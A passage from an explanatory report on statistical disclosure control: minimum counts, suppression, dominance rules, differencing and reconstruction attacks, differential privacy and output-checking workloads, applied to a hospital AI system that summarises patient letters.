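| ONS enclave, research outputs | 10 | Replaced 3 in 2003 |
| Statistics Iceland, research outputs | 5 to 10 | As low as 3 for data on firms, if the researcher has not linked in outside data |
| British government household surveys | 3 | 2 if nobody is likely to know who took part |
| ONS business surveys | 5 | By law, ONS may not reveal the exact number of respondents behind a figure if there are fewer than five |
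| Central Statistics Office, Ireland | Staff decide; 5 is common for business data | 1 may be acceptable for national crime figures |
| Secure facilities in the British public sector, as of 2022 | 3 to 30 | One uses 5, but 10 for more sensitive data |

An office may set a higher threshold for sensitive data partly to show the public and the data's owner that it is taking extra care, even where the practical effect on risk is small. Ritchie knows of one organisation that requires a minimum count of thirty for researchers' outputs and a lower one for its own statistics.

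A hospital choosing a threshold for its AI system could reasonably adopt the one its data suppliers already use. It would gain little from a long debate about whether seven is safer than ten, because what it counts and whether it counts correctly will matter more.

### Suppression and rounding

Suppose a table shows how 40 complaints ended: 2 in compensation, 18 in an apology and 20 in no action. The threshold is ten, so the hospital replaces the 2 with a cross. This achieves nothing, because anyone can recover the figure from the total:

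40 − 18 − 20 = 2

The usual remedy is secondary suppression, hiding another cell to protect the first. If the hospital also hides the 18, readers learn only that the two hidden figures add up to 20, but they lose a harmless number that some may have wanted. The hospital could instead keep the 18 and change the total to 38, but readers could then work out the hidden figure from any other table that gives the true total of 40.

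Tables with totals in both directions are harder. Linehan and Dineen imagine that Ireland has 98 coal-mining firms and two secretive uranium miners, one in each of two regions. Somebody hides all the uranium figures and, for safety, the whole row for one region:

| | Coal | Uranium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 49 | hidden | 50 |
| East and Midlands | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Total | 98 | hidden | 100 |

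Five of the nine figures are missing, but a reader can work them all out by subtraction. The missing regional total is 100 − 50 = 50, and the missing coal figure is 98 − 49 = 49. Subtracting the coal figures from the totals then gives one uranium firm in each region and two in all.

Specialist software avoids this by calculating the range of values a reader could infer for each hidden cell. In an example from sdcTools, four hidden cells form a square whose rows add up to 7 and 3 and whose columns add up to 6 and 4. The top-left cell can't exceed its column total of 6. The cell below it can't exceed its row total of 3, so the top-left cell must be at least 3. The reader knows that it lies between 3 and 6, and the office has to decide whether that range is wide enough. For researchers' tables, the Irish office also has a cruder tool, a spreadsheet script that hides each small cell together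 with some of its neighbours. The script is quick, but it removes so much information that Linehan and Dineen advise against using it on the office's own publications.

Rounding leaves every cell filled but makes its exact value uncertain. Rounded to the nearest ten, the complaints become 0, 20 and 20, with a total of 40, so a reader can't tell whether anyone received compensation. Rounding can fail too, because totals that an office rounds separately may not match their parts. If four cells each show 5 and their total shows 10, all rounded to the nearest five, then each cell holds at least 3 and the four together hold at least 12. The total can't be more than 12, so each cell must hold exactly 3.

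For research outputs, Ritchie prefers merging categories, so the hospital would report 20 complaints that ended in "compensation or an apology". Researchers who rethink their categories tend to use the new ones in every table, which makes differencing less likely, whereas suppression repairs one table at a time. Secondary suppression suits official statistics better because statistical offices plan their tables in advance and want the totals to agree.

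An AI system's prose can repeat these mistakes. A report might state that 18 of 40 complaints ended in an apology and 20 in no action, and that it omits the rest for confidentiality. Readers can subtract to find that the omitted count is 2, just as they could from the failed table. Vague wording can protect that count somewhat as rounding does, but only if the rest of the report is equally vague.

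### When everyone in a group has the trait

Thresholds guard against small counts, but class disclosure can happen with counts of any size. Suppose a clinic reports that all 400 people who attended in March tested positive for an infection. The figure passes a threshold of 10, 100 or 300, but anyone who knows that a neighbour attended in March can infer that the neighbour tested positive. If there were 4,000 patients, the figure would pass by a wider margin and expose ten times as many people.

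A check for class disclosure therefore also needs to count the people in the group who do not have the trait. Statistics Iceland expresses this check as a percentage limit. No cell may contain more than a set share of its row or column, and the office sets that share between 85% and 95%. In the diabetes table, 18 of 20 men had the genetic marker, so the cell holds 90% of its row. It would fail at 85% and pass at 95%.

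Some empty cells, called structural zeros, are harmless because nothing could ever be counted in them, so checkers let them through. Statistics Iceland gives the example of children under five with the highest level of education. Ritchie gives a less obvious one from British wage data for 2002, where all 1,366 sixteen-year-olds in the table were paid at or above the minimum wage. There was no minimum wage for people of that age, so this only looks like a class disclosure.

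Ritchie separates structural zeros, where a combination is impossible, from "evidential" zeros, which are possible but unsurprising, such as no sixteen-year-olds with a university degree. A count of one in a structurally empty cell means the data contain an error. But one sixteen-year-old graduate may be a child prodigy who has been in the newspapers, in which case the rest of that row describes an identifiable person.

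Zeros also reveal less in a small sample. If a survey covers 1% of a town and finds nobody with a certain illness, many residents may still have it. The Government Analysis Function does not normally treat such zeros as a risk. But a sensitive corpus is rarely a small sample. A hospital's letters cover all its patients, so a zero in a summary of them usually means that no patient has the illness.

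Software can flag every zero and every 100%, but it can't identify the structural ones unless somebody has specified them. A language model could probably identify a count of zero toddlers with degrees as structural. It would be less likely to identify a result that follows from a wage rule from 2002, so a person should confirm any exception that depends on a law or on how an organisation defines its categories.

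### Dominance rules

A minimum count does not always protect totals and averages. sdcTools describes a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The count is far above typical thresholds, but the published total is nearly that company's own figure.

Two formulas catch this. Put the contributions to a total X in order of size, so that x₁ is the largest, x₂ the next, and so on. Under the (n,k) rule, a total is unsafe if the n largest contributors make up more than k per cent of it:

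x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X

Under the p% rule, a total is unsafe if everything except the two largest contributions comes to less than p per cent of the largest:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The p% rule is based on what the second-largest contributor could work out, since that contributor can make the best guess at the largest contributor's figure. Subtracting its own figure from the total leaves the largest contributor's figure plus everybody else's. If the others' figures are tiny, the guess is close.

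Take ten firms with a combined turnover of 1,000. One has 820, another has 120, and the remaining eight share 60. The cell passes a threshold of ten. An outsider who treats the whole total as the largest firm's turnover overestimates it by 22%. The second firm does better, because it can subtract its own 120:

1,000 − 120 = 880, and 880 / 820 = 1.073

Its estimate is only 7.3% too high, so the cell fails a 10% rule. Other rules in use produce different results for the same ten firms.

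| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10 | 10 contributors | Passes |
| (1,90): largest may not exceed 90% | 820 is 82% | Passes |
| (2,90): two largest may not exceed 90% | 940 is 94% | Fails |
| p% rule with p = 10 | 60 is less than 82 | Fails |
| p% rule with p = 5 | 60 is more than 41 | Passes |

The (1,k) rule is weak because it ignores what the second-largest firm knows. In sdcTools' example, two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. Neither firm's share is near the 90% threshold, so the rule allows the total to be published, but the second firm can subtract its own figure and estimate the first's to within 2%. The (2,k) rule sometimes blocks totals that reveal little, so sdcTools recommends the p% rule.

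An office should also keep its p and k secret. Suppose it publishes the total of 1,000 and everyone knows that it applies a 5% rule. The second firm then knows that its estimate of 880 for the largest firm's turnover is at least 5% too high, because otherwise the office would have withheld the total. The largest firm's turnover is therefore at most 880 / 1.05, or about 838, which is within 2.2% of the true figure. Statistics Iceland publishes only a range for p, from 5 to 15. For averages and similar figures, it adds a stricter limit that it does publish, which is that no single contributor may account for more than half.

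### Why checkers often skip the dominance test

A table showing ten firms with a total of 1,000 looks the same whether one firm has 820 or each has 100, so a checker who sees only the table can't apply either formula. Ritchie says dominance leaves no clue in the statistic, and asks checkers to test for it only "if possible". In manual checking, that means if the researcher has supplied the extra figures. Otherwise the checker has to judge from general knowledge of the data. In practice, checkers often don't do the test.

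Ritchie is not very worried about this. An attacker can't see dominance either, and the second-largest firm has to know that it is second and that the other eight firms are small. Otherwise 880 is only a ceiling, and the largest firm's figure could be well below it. In the British oil industry, where BP and Shell are much larger than the rest, Ritchie expects that each already knows far more about the other than it could learn from a published total. Checkers should worry only if the group is easy to recognise, the largest members are easy to identify, and each of these is as large as all the smaller ones combined. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a set of slides for British researchers, also describes dominance as rare and large numbers of observations as the best protection.

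This advice is sound for most social data, where one person, like the footballer in a small village, rarely makes up much of a total. It is less reassuring for business data, because companies usually know who leads their market, and firms whose figures are exposed may answer the next survey inaccurately or not at all. Software that runs where the records are can do the check easily. Ritchie's project has built it into its tool, which can rank the contributions before anyone requests a release. An enclave that lets agents produce tables could require the same check. For each total, the enclave's own code would calculate the number of contributors and the shares of the largest two, and show them to the checker but not to the recipient.

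### Counting people behind a text

A sentence about a group describes some number of people, as a table cell does. Suppose the hospital's report on complaints includes the sentence "Patients on the fracture unit waited a long time for pain relief", and the system found this in 14 letters. Nine are from one man who wrote again after every reply, two are from his daughter about the same stay, and the other three are each from a different patient. The sentence passes a threshold of ten letters, although it describes the experience of four patients.

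Counting passages would be worse than counting documents, because systems that search documents usually cut them into short pieces, and a single long letter could supply a dozen. Statisticians have long had the same problem with data on companies with several branches. With sdcTools, offices add up everything that belongs to one company before applying any rule, and Ritchie treats four surgeries under one health authority, or five census respondents from one family, as a single contributor. The equivalent for text is to link every document to the people it concerns and count each person once.

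It is not always obvious whom to count. A complaint involves the patient, the relative who wrote it and the accused nurse. If twelve patients complained about rough handling on the night shift and one nurse works that shift, a sentence about their complaints describes twelve patients but only one nurse. The system has to apply the threshold separately to each group that the hospital has promised to protect.

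The minimum count also has to apply to each sentence. A report on a thousand complaints has about a thousand contributors, but that doesn't protect the patient whose fall from a window it mentions. Every added detail shrinks the group, just as another column does in a table. Many patients waited for pain relief, fewer did so after a hip operation, and perhaps one did on Christmas Eve. The count must therefore cover only the people who match every detail in the sentence, not everyone who fits its general topic. Percentages need the same treatment as in Ritchie's simulations. "All but 4% of the 50 patients were satisfied" has a base of 50 but reveals that two people were not satisfied.

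Some systems that summarise people's conversations with AI already use minimum counts. Dominance checks are still needed, because a text can have enough contributors and be mostly about one of them.

### A summary that rests on one file

An AI system might summarise what ten patients said about a clinic using 100 passages, of which 82 come from the file of one patient who had been ill for years, 12 from another patient, and six from the other eight combined. The summary covers ten people, but its account of "typical" experiences, its order of events and its vivid details will nearly all come from the first patient. Someone who knows him may recognise him in it. The second patient can also infer things about him, since anything in the summary that didn't happen to her probably happened to him.

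A reviewer can adapt the (1,k) rule to this case by measuring each person's share of the supporting material instead of money. Statistics Iceland's limit of one half for averages would be a sensible starting point, although nobody has shown that it suits text. If one person's share exceeds that limit, the system could cap the number of passages it takes from each person, rewrite the summary, or pass it to a human reader. The p% rule doesn't adapt as well because it depends on adding and subtracting amounts.

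A limit on each person's share of the material can miss disclosures about people who contributed little. A firm's turnover of £1,000 can't reveal much in a total of £1 million, but one short passage can contain a patient's diagnosis. A patient who supplied 1% of the material can still be the only person a sentence describes. The dominance limit protects against a summary that appears to cover a group but mostly tells one person's story, and it is useful only together with a minimum number of people behind every sentence.

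### What the system has to record

A reviewer cannot do either check from the finished text alone. The system has to save a list of the documents it used and the people each document concerns, and link each sentence to the people whose records support it. For class disclosure, it also needs the size of the group and the number of members for whom the sentence is untrue. An agent that works in stages must keep these links at every stage. Otherwise, if it summarises each month's letters and then combines the twelve summaries, the final text appears to have twelve sources and the number of patients is lost.

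There are several ways to trace a sentence to its sources, and they supply different parts of this record.

| Method | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the documents the system retrieved | Whose records the model could have drawn on | Overstates the count, because the model may have ignored most of them |
| Citations the model writes into its answer | Which documents the model presents as support | The model can cite a letter that doesn't support the sentence, or leave out one that does |
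| Citations that a second model or a person has checked against the letters | At least how many people the sentence fits | Understates the count if the first model missed some letters |
| Writing the text again without one person's file | How much that person shaped the text | Needs a new run for each person, and two runs can differ by chance |

Overstating the count is the dangerous mistake when applying a threshold, because it lets through a sentence about one person. A log alone is therefore not enough. Checked citations err towards understating the count, which is safer, and they show how many people the sentence fits, which is the relevant number. A sentence that truly fits twelve patients singles out none of them, even if the model took the wording from one letter.

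Dominance depends on influence, which citations don't measure. The most direct test is to remove a person's file, write the summary again and see how much changes. For a summary of 200 patients, this takes 200 extra runs, and more if the reviewer wants to rule out chance differences. Testing only the two or three people who supplied the most material would be practical and would catch the example above, but it could miss a patient whose single letter shaped the summary's tone.

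All of these methods assume that the model's information about the patients comes only from documents it was given for the task. If developers also trained it on the letters, its output may include memorized details, and no log will show whose letter they came from. Finding out whether a trained model has memorized details about small groups is a separate problem.

Counting first and writing afterwards is more dependable, and it avoids having to trace a finished sentence back to the records to get its count. A model reads the records one patient at a time and answers a fixed question, such as whether the patient waited more than an hour for pain relief. Ordinary code counts the yes and no answers, applies the threshold and the check for class disclosure, and forwards only the figures that pass both. This works only for questions that somebody thought of in advance or that a first reading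 of the letters suggested.

The model will also misread some letters, which gives the hospital a reason besides differencing to set its threshold above three. If one "yes" in five is wrong, a count of three may include only two correctly counted patients, while a count of ten probably includes about eight. The hospital can estimate the error rate by having a person read a sample of the letters, and then choose a threshold high enough that the true count is unlikely to fall below three.

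## Checking a release against earlier releases

Minimum counts and dominance limits apply to one figure at a time. Neither would have protected the highest earner in Ritchie's village, whose earnings of £300,000 anyone can work out from two means. The means cover 16 and 15 people, so both pass the usual threshold of ten. To prevent this, a checker looking at the second mean has to know that someone has already released the first, perhaps to a different researcher several years ago.

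### Why the comparison is never complete

In the Eurostat report, Green and colleagues call this problem unsolvable in theory, because any past or future output might combine with the new one. A checker can't compare a table with one that nobody has requested yet, and an enclave can't recall a table it released last year. It can only refuse the second mean, even though the researcher who requested it did nothing wrong.

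Past outputs alone are already too many. Comparing a new output with each of N stored ones takes N comparisons, but some disclosures need three outputs. Suppose an enclave has released three counts for one small town: 60 men, 45 smokers, and 103 people who are men or smokers or both. Adding the first two counts the male smokers twice, so

60 + 45 − 103 = 2

There are two male smokers. Any two of these counts differ by at least 43 people, so comparing them two at a time does not reveal the problem. A checker would have to compare each new output with every pair of earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows as N², where N is the number of earlier outputs. With groups of three it grows as N³. If an archive held one output from each of the 73,000 jobs that LISSY handled in 2018, checking the next output would take 73,000 comparisons with single outputs, about 2.7 billion with pairs and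 about 65 trillion with groups of three.

Software also needs information about what the variables mean. Green and colleagues imagine two results from one survey, a highest salary of €25,000 among people aged 18 to 23 and of €35,000 among people aged 18 to 24. Somebody aged 24 therefore earned €35,000, but a program can work that out only if that information shows that the second age band contains the first. If the results came from surveys taken some months apart, the inference is only probable, because some people will have had birthdays in between.

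Every statistical office therefore compares a release with only what Green and colleagues call a "reasonable" set of outputs, such as the same researcher's recent outputs or the office's own outputs from the same dataset. A threshold well above three adds some further margin. Two researchers on separate projects could still release tables that differ by one person without anybody noticing. Ritchie's guide accepts this kind of gap because output checking is meant to catch honest mistakes, while access controls deal with deliberate attackers. This works in an enclave, where a harmful pair of tables has to arise by accident and a reader then has to find it. It fails if users can ask as many questions as they like and choose them so that the answers reveal more in combination.

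### Rebuilding records from totals

With enough totals, a reader can work out every record behind them. For example, if a system reports how many of any three patients in a group of four have a certain condition, a reader can use the totals for all four possible sets of three to work out which patients have it.

| Patients counted | Number with the condition |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| A, B, D | 1 |
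| A, C, D | 2 |
| B, C, D | 1 |

Every answer covers three patients, and no answer is "all" or "none". The four answers add up to 6, and each patient appears in three of them, so two patients have the condition. Since two of A, B and C have it, D doesn't. The same subtraction shows that A and C have the condition and B doesn't.

Adding a little noise to the answers doesn't prevent this. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database with one yes-or-no value for each of n people, and a system that reports, with some error, how many yeses any subset contains. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) restates their theorem that if every error grows more slowly than the square root of n, on the order of n log² n questions are enough to recover all but a vanishing share of the values. The attacker asks about many random subsets, then uses standard optimisation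 software to find a column of yeses and noes that fits every answer to within the permitted error. A column that is wrong about many people would fail to fit at least some of the answers.

For 10,000 patients the square root is 100, so a system that answers enough questions has to be wrong by about 100 patients each time to prevent reconstruction. That figure is approximate because the theorem gives only the rate at which the error must grow. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that the theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. An attacker must also be able to select the right subsets, and many systems don't allow that.

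### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tried reconstruction on its own publications. In 2010 it had swapped some households between places and then published counts for single census blocks, some with only one resident. Because it assumed that tables were safer than individual records, it was far more careful with the records, releasing only a 10% sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

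In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild the census records from 34 of the bureau's 180 sets of tables. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gave the resident's race as white, another showed a man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed that he wasn't Hispanic. No single table contained all of this. For larger blocks, the team used software to search for a set of records that would reproduce every table. The 34 sets hold about 5 billion independent figures on 309 million people, or roughly 16 per person, and each person's record has only five items: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

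The team then calculated how far two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution exists if ages over 21 are grouped into bands. Anybody can confirm this from public data, and so know that their copy of the records for those blocks exactly matches the bureau's file after swapping. When the team left out two of the 34 sets of tables, both on race, the number of people fell to 83 million, so those two sets exposed another 14 million.

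*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) disputed what the attack proved, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. The calculation of differences answers much of this objection, because at most 20.1% of records nationally can vary between reconstructions, however many there are. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) adds that correcting the mathematics in Muralidhar's analysis gives results similar to the bureau's.

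A stronger objection is that the attack does little better than guessing. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) cites an exercise in which Ruggles and Van Riper assigned ages and sexes at random and assumed that 78% of people share the majority race and ethnicity of their block. They matched 41% of records, while the Census Bureau's attack had matched 45%.

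Abowd and colleagues tested this by comparing their reconstruction with two ways of guessing a person's race and ethnicity from their neighbours. In the table below, the attacker already knows everyone's address, sex and age. The last column covers people who differ from most of their neighbours, are the only person of their sex and age band on the block, and live where only one reconstruction is possible.

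| Method | Share of guesses that were right, everybody | Share right, people who stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's answers | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics are right about the population as a whole. With less accurate, commercially available data on names and addresses, guessing the most common answer even beat the reconstruction, by 45.9% to 41.2%. But a national average doesn't show the risk to the people who need protection. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are white. Anyone can guess that a resident there is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never returned her census form. But if she is the only Asian resident of a white block, guesses based on her neighbours will be wrong,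 and the right answer in the tables can only have come from her own form. On this reasoning, a breach occurs when an outsider learns something because a particular person's record was included.

The experiment has limits. The 95.2% comes from 2.4 million guesses about a group of 3.4 million, using address, sex and age data copied from the census itself. With commercial data, the attack was as accurate for such people but correctly identified only about 560,000. The attack recovered only race and ethnicity. The team say other tables could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they didn't attempt this. They were also defending the system the bureau had by then adopted for 2020.

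Another disputed attack ranks reconstructed records by confidence. According to *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023), the rare records in those reconstructions almost never occurred in the real data. That weakens the general case against tables, but it doesn't affect blocks where only one set of records fits the published tables.

### Systems that add a little noise

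The census tables were fixed in advance, whereas query systems let users choose their own tables. Two well-known query systems tried to make this safe by adding small random errors.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' TableBuilder lets people make tables from census data. It shifts each count by a small random amount and shows very small counts as zero. Repeating a query and averaging the answers doesn't reveal the true count, because the system adds the same error whenever a count covers the same people.

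Asghar and Kaafar (2019) showed in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* that a user can average out the errors a system adds to its counts, even if repeating a question returns the same error. Suppose she wants the exact number of people aged 17 to 27 in a suburb. She asks for the number aged 17 to 20 and the number aged 21 to 27, adds the two answers, then does the same with other ways of splitting the ages. Eleven ages can be split into two groups in 1,023 ways. Each group contains a different set of people, so each answer has a new error, while the true sum stays the same. If the errors run from −2 to +2, the average of 200 such sums has a typical error of about 0.14, and rounding it gives the exact count. To uncover a small count that the system shows as zero, she uses this method to count a large group with and without the small one, then subtracts.

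For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar used artificial data, which they queried through the same algorithm. With 400 queries for each of 107 categories, they recovered every count, including all six that the system had hidden. With 100 queries for each, they recovered 104 of the 107. The bureau acknowledged the weakness and planned to cap each user's queries, give unregistered guests only coarse data, and monitor the logs.

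Aircloak promised that its commercial product Diffix would answer unlimited questions with little noise. The noise it adds to each answer depends on the question's wording and the people it covers, and it rejects questions about very few people. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) attacked Diffix during a contest that Aircloak ran to find weaknesses. They needed random subsets of customers, but each condition in a question added more noise, so they did arithmetic on the customer number and selected customers by a single digit of the result. From 3,500 questions about 73 loans, with a typical error of 4 on each answer, they correctly identified which loans had a particular status. They also got perfect results on three larger groups. Aircloak later said it had fixed the weakness.

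Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, needed far fewer questions because they used the noise as evidence. They asked pairs of questions that were identical except that one excluded the victim, and repeated each pair with a redundant condition, such as "not retired" for people aged 23. The gap between the two answers hardly varies if the victim lacks the trait, because both questions then cover the same people, but it varies much more if the victim has the trait, because the noise changes. One version, using at most 32 questions per person, could target 55% of people and was right about 92% of them.

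Paul Francis, who wrote the *Note on the Misinterpretation* of the census attack, also helped design Diffix. Diffix's designers responded to an early version of Gadotti and colleagues' attack by saying that real datasets rarely met its conditions. The later version checks whether those conditions are met, and it worked on four realistic datasets.

### Differential privacy

These failures have a common cause, which is that the noise stayed small however many questions people asked. Asghar and Kaafar calculate that it has to grow at least with the square root of the number of questions, the same rate that theorists had found for reconstruction. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, builds this in. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records. A procedure M is differentially private with privacy loss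 ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

An output is therefore almost as likely without any one person's records as with them. When ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a neighbour is in the data can become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the output.

Losses add up over questions because the factors multiply. Ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 1, which is a factor of 2.7, and the neighbour's suspicion can reach 73%. After a hundred such answers, the total is 10 and the factor is about 22,000, which is effectively no protection. Losses add up this way no matter who asks or how the questions overlap, so nobody has to compare outputs in pairs or threes. The data owner sets a total, called a privacy budget, subtracts each answer's loss from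 it, and stops answering when the budget runs out.

The usual method for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, at a scale of 1/ε. Splitting a fixed budget among more counts adds more noise to each. For large numbers of questions, more careful accounting allows less noise if the owner accepts a very small chance, say one in a million, of a larger loss. The table shows the typical error on each count for a total ε of 1.

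| Counts released | Losses simply added | Tighter accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 141 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 535 |

An error of 54 hardly matters to a hospital counting 12,000 patients, but it makes a count of 40 complaints useless. Averages lose even more accuracy. To publish the village's mean earnings, the owner must first cap each person's earnings in the calculation at, say, £100,000. Only the top earner exceeds that cap, but applying it lowers the mean from £49,125 to £36,625. At an ε of 1, the added noise then changes the result by about £6,250 on average. In a town of 16,000 people, the same noise would change the mean by about £6.

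The guarantee also depends on which records the owner counts as belonging to one person. If the hospital sets an ε of 0.1 for each letter, the man who wrote nine letters about his stay has a total privacy loss of 0.9. The guarantee also doesn't hide facts about a group, such as the racial make-up of Lincoln County, that would be just as visible if any one member's records were left out.

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 results. Abowd and colleagues ran that system on the 2010 data and repeated their attack. For people who stand out, the share of correct guesses fell from 95% to 22%, about what an attacker would get by guessing in proportion to the block's answers. When half of all households were swapped to new places instead, the share was still 78%. Differential privacy reduced accuracy mainly in small places. In blocks of fewer than ten people, only 8% of the system's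 records matched real ones, compared with 77% in blocks of 1,000 or more.

These costs are politically contentious. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has set the rules for the bureau's statistics since 4 June 2026. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines) reproduces its priorities, which are to merge categories first, hide figures only as a last resort, and never add noise. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork and others, 2026) argues that the rules will make the statistics less useful, weaken protection, or both.

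*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (APDU, 2026) reports that by August the order had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a major source of local data. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Census leaders said that month they were not discontinuing any product. Merged categories contain exact counts, so the bureau will again have to consider what its tables reveal when combined.

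### A model that answers any number of questions

A chatbot that searches a hospital's letters is a more flexible query system than Diffix or TableBuilder. Those systems restricted what users could ask, and attackers still found ways to describe the groups they needed, whereas a chatbot accepts any description in plain language. A user can ask how many patients came in with alcohol withdrawal in March and get 23, then ask for the same number without one village and get 22, which shows that one of the patients came from that village. A reviewer who reads either answer alone will find nothing wrong with it. Written statements can be combined in the same way, for instance if one says that every patient but one went home within a week and another says who stayed longest.

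The user may mean no harm. An agent writing a report on complaints might ask 200 questions and combine the answers into a description of one patient to make the report more specific. The model's mistakes offer little protection. If it miscounts a little differently each time, a user can ask repeatedly and average the results, as Asghar and Kaafar did.

The obvious remedy is to log which patients each count covers and withhold a new count if its patients differ from those in an earlier count by fewer than ten people. This catches the March and village examples. The check has to cover all users, because two colleagues can ask one question each. But it misses the example with three counts of men and smokers, and checking every combination of counts soon becomes impossible. Comparing the wording of questions works even less well, because different words can describe the same patients.

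People can review the log as well. Gadotti and colleagues recommend that known users log in, so that the operator can suspend an account and investigate it, even when an attack comes to light long afterwards. They concede that an attacker can vary the questions and hide them among ordinary ones. Asghar and Kaafar add that the questions in their attack could pass for normal work, such as checking the balance of men and women across occupations. A log therefore deters staff who could lose their jobs, but it won't reliably stop an outsider with a new account. The log is also sensitive, since it shows whom people have asked about.

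Refusing a question can reveal the answer. Suppose the system has reported that the longest stay among patients A, B and C was 40 days, and a user now asks for the longest stay among A and B. If that is also 40 days, the system answers, because the answer doesn't reveal any one patient's stay. If it is shorter, the answer would show that C stayed 40 days, so the system refuses, but the user can infer C's stay from the refusal. To avoid this, the system has to decide whether to refuse from the questions alone, and it will then refuse many harmless ones.

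A cap on questions would have to be very low, because two exact answers are enough for differencing. Against noisy systems, Gadotti and colleagues needed 32 questions per person, and 100 questions per category removed most of TableBuilder's noise. Agents could also get around a per-account cap by opening new sessions, so the hospital would have to count questions by project, as with exceptions. Gadotti and colleagues suggest charges or delays as a milder alternative, which would slow automated questioning but not stop a patient attacker.

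Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that covers combinations nobody has thought of, and it works for counts. But a chatbot answering 500 questions a day would reach the 10,000 in the table's last row in under three weeks. Privacy losses don't expire, so the budget for a given set of letters is never restored.

Written answers are harder, but the idea can be applied to short ones. The hospital divides 1,000 patients into 50 groups of 20 and has a model answer the question separately from each group's letters. If the question is what troubles patients most at night, the model might answer noise for 31 groups, pain relief for 12 and food for seven. One patient can change only one group's answer, so the system adds a random error to each of the three tallies and reports the answer with the highest result. At an ε of 0.5 the errors would be about 4 to 6, and noise would almost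 always come first. If the groups instead voted on every word of a 200-word reply, the total privacy loss would be 100, which is too high to protect anyone. The groups should therefore vote only on the finding, and a second model without access to the letters should write the sentence. The system can't answer questions about a single patient, because it is designed so that no single patient can noticeably affect its answers.

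Some users don't need these protections. Asghar and Kaafar asked why a trusted user should get distorted figures, and were told that a user such as a journalist might publish the exact ones. They point out that the system could then protect only the figures the journalist wants to publish. In a hospital, a ward manager who is entitled to read the letters could see exact answers on screen, and only what she sends elsewhere would be checked. Enclaves already work this way.

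For everybody else, the hospital could limit the figures instead of the questions. It would decide on a set of tables, such as complaints by ward, month and subject, and check them together or add noise to them once. The chatbot would then answer from these tables and have no access to the letters. However many questions people asked, they would learn no more than the tables show, so nobody would need to compare one answer with another. The Census Bureau did something similar for 2020, when it produced both its tables and a file of individual records from a single set of protected statistics. The chatbot would have to turn down any question that the tables don't cover. The hospital could collect those questions and decide every few months which new tables to add. It would have to check against everything it had already released only when it added tables.

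## What review costs in staff and time

Hospital staff need to review only the approved tables if a chatbot can answer only from them. If it can draw on the letters, somebody has to review its answers, and the hospital needs to know how long that takes. Enclaves have published some figures on their own reviews.

### Minutes of work, days of waiting

The most detailed figures come from the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service*, which covers the 447 requests that researchers made between July 2021 and October 2022. The median request contained five files, and a few contained more than 30. Requests grew from under 10 a month in 2021 to more than 40 by late 2022.

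Checkers replied to 91% of requests within seven days and to 49% within two, but the reviews themselves took minutes. Between August and October 2022, checkers logged their time on 75 requests. About 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30, but reviews of 30 to 40 minutes used just over 30% of the checkers' time. If an average review takes 15 minutes, 40 requests a month with two checkers each take 20 hours, or less than three working days, not counting correspondence with researchers. In February 2025 the Bennett Institute reported that most requests took under seven days and most checks under 30 minutes.

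Larger services have kept researchers waiting longer. ONS has more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any time, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025). Two people check every output independently and by hand, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. ONS aims to finish within five working days. In May 2023, ONS advised researchers in its newsletter, *Service updates*, to allow at least 10 because demand was high and staff were few. By September it was giving priority to code and to results that were ready to publish. In November it put the recent average at close to 15.

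The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC), a network of secure American sites for research on census and other federal records, tell researchers to expect even longer waits. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) advises allowing at least eight weeks for a typical output, and FSRDC (2026) reduces this to six. Staff do not speed up reviews for conference deadlines. Because these are planning figures rather than measured averages, they probably exaggerate the gap with Britain.

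FSRDC also offers a shorter route for researchers who need only early feedback. They can ask to release a result's sign (whether the effect is positive or negative) and statistical significance (whether chance could easily explain it). In 2024 this typically took a week. A chatbot could similarly report that complaints about a ward rose, without giving the numbers. Like FSRDC, it would also need a minimum count, because a "yes" about a single patient can reveal as much as a number.

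### Two checkers

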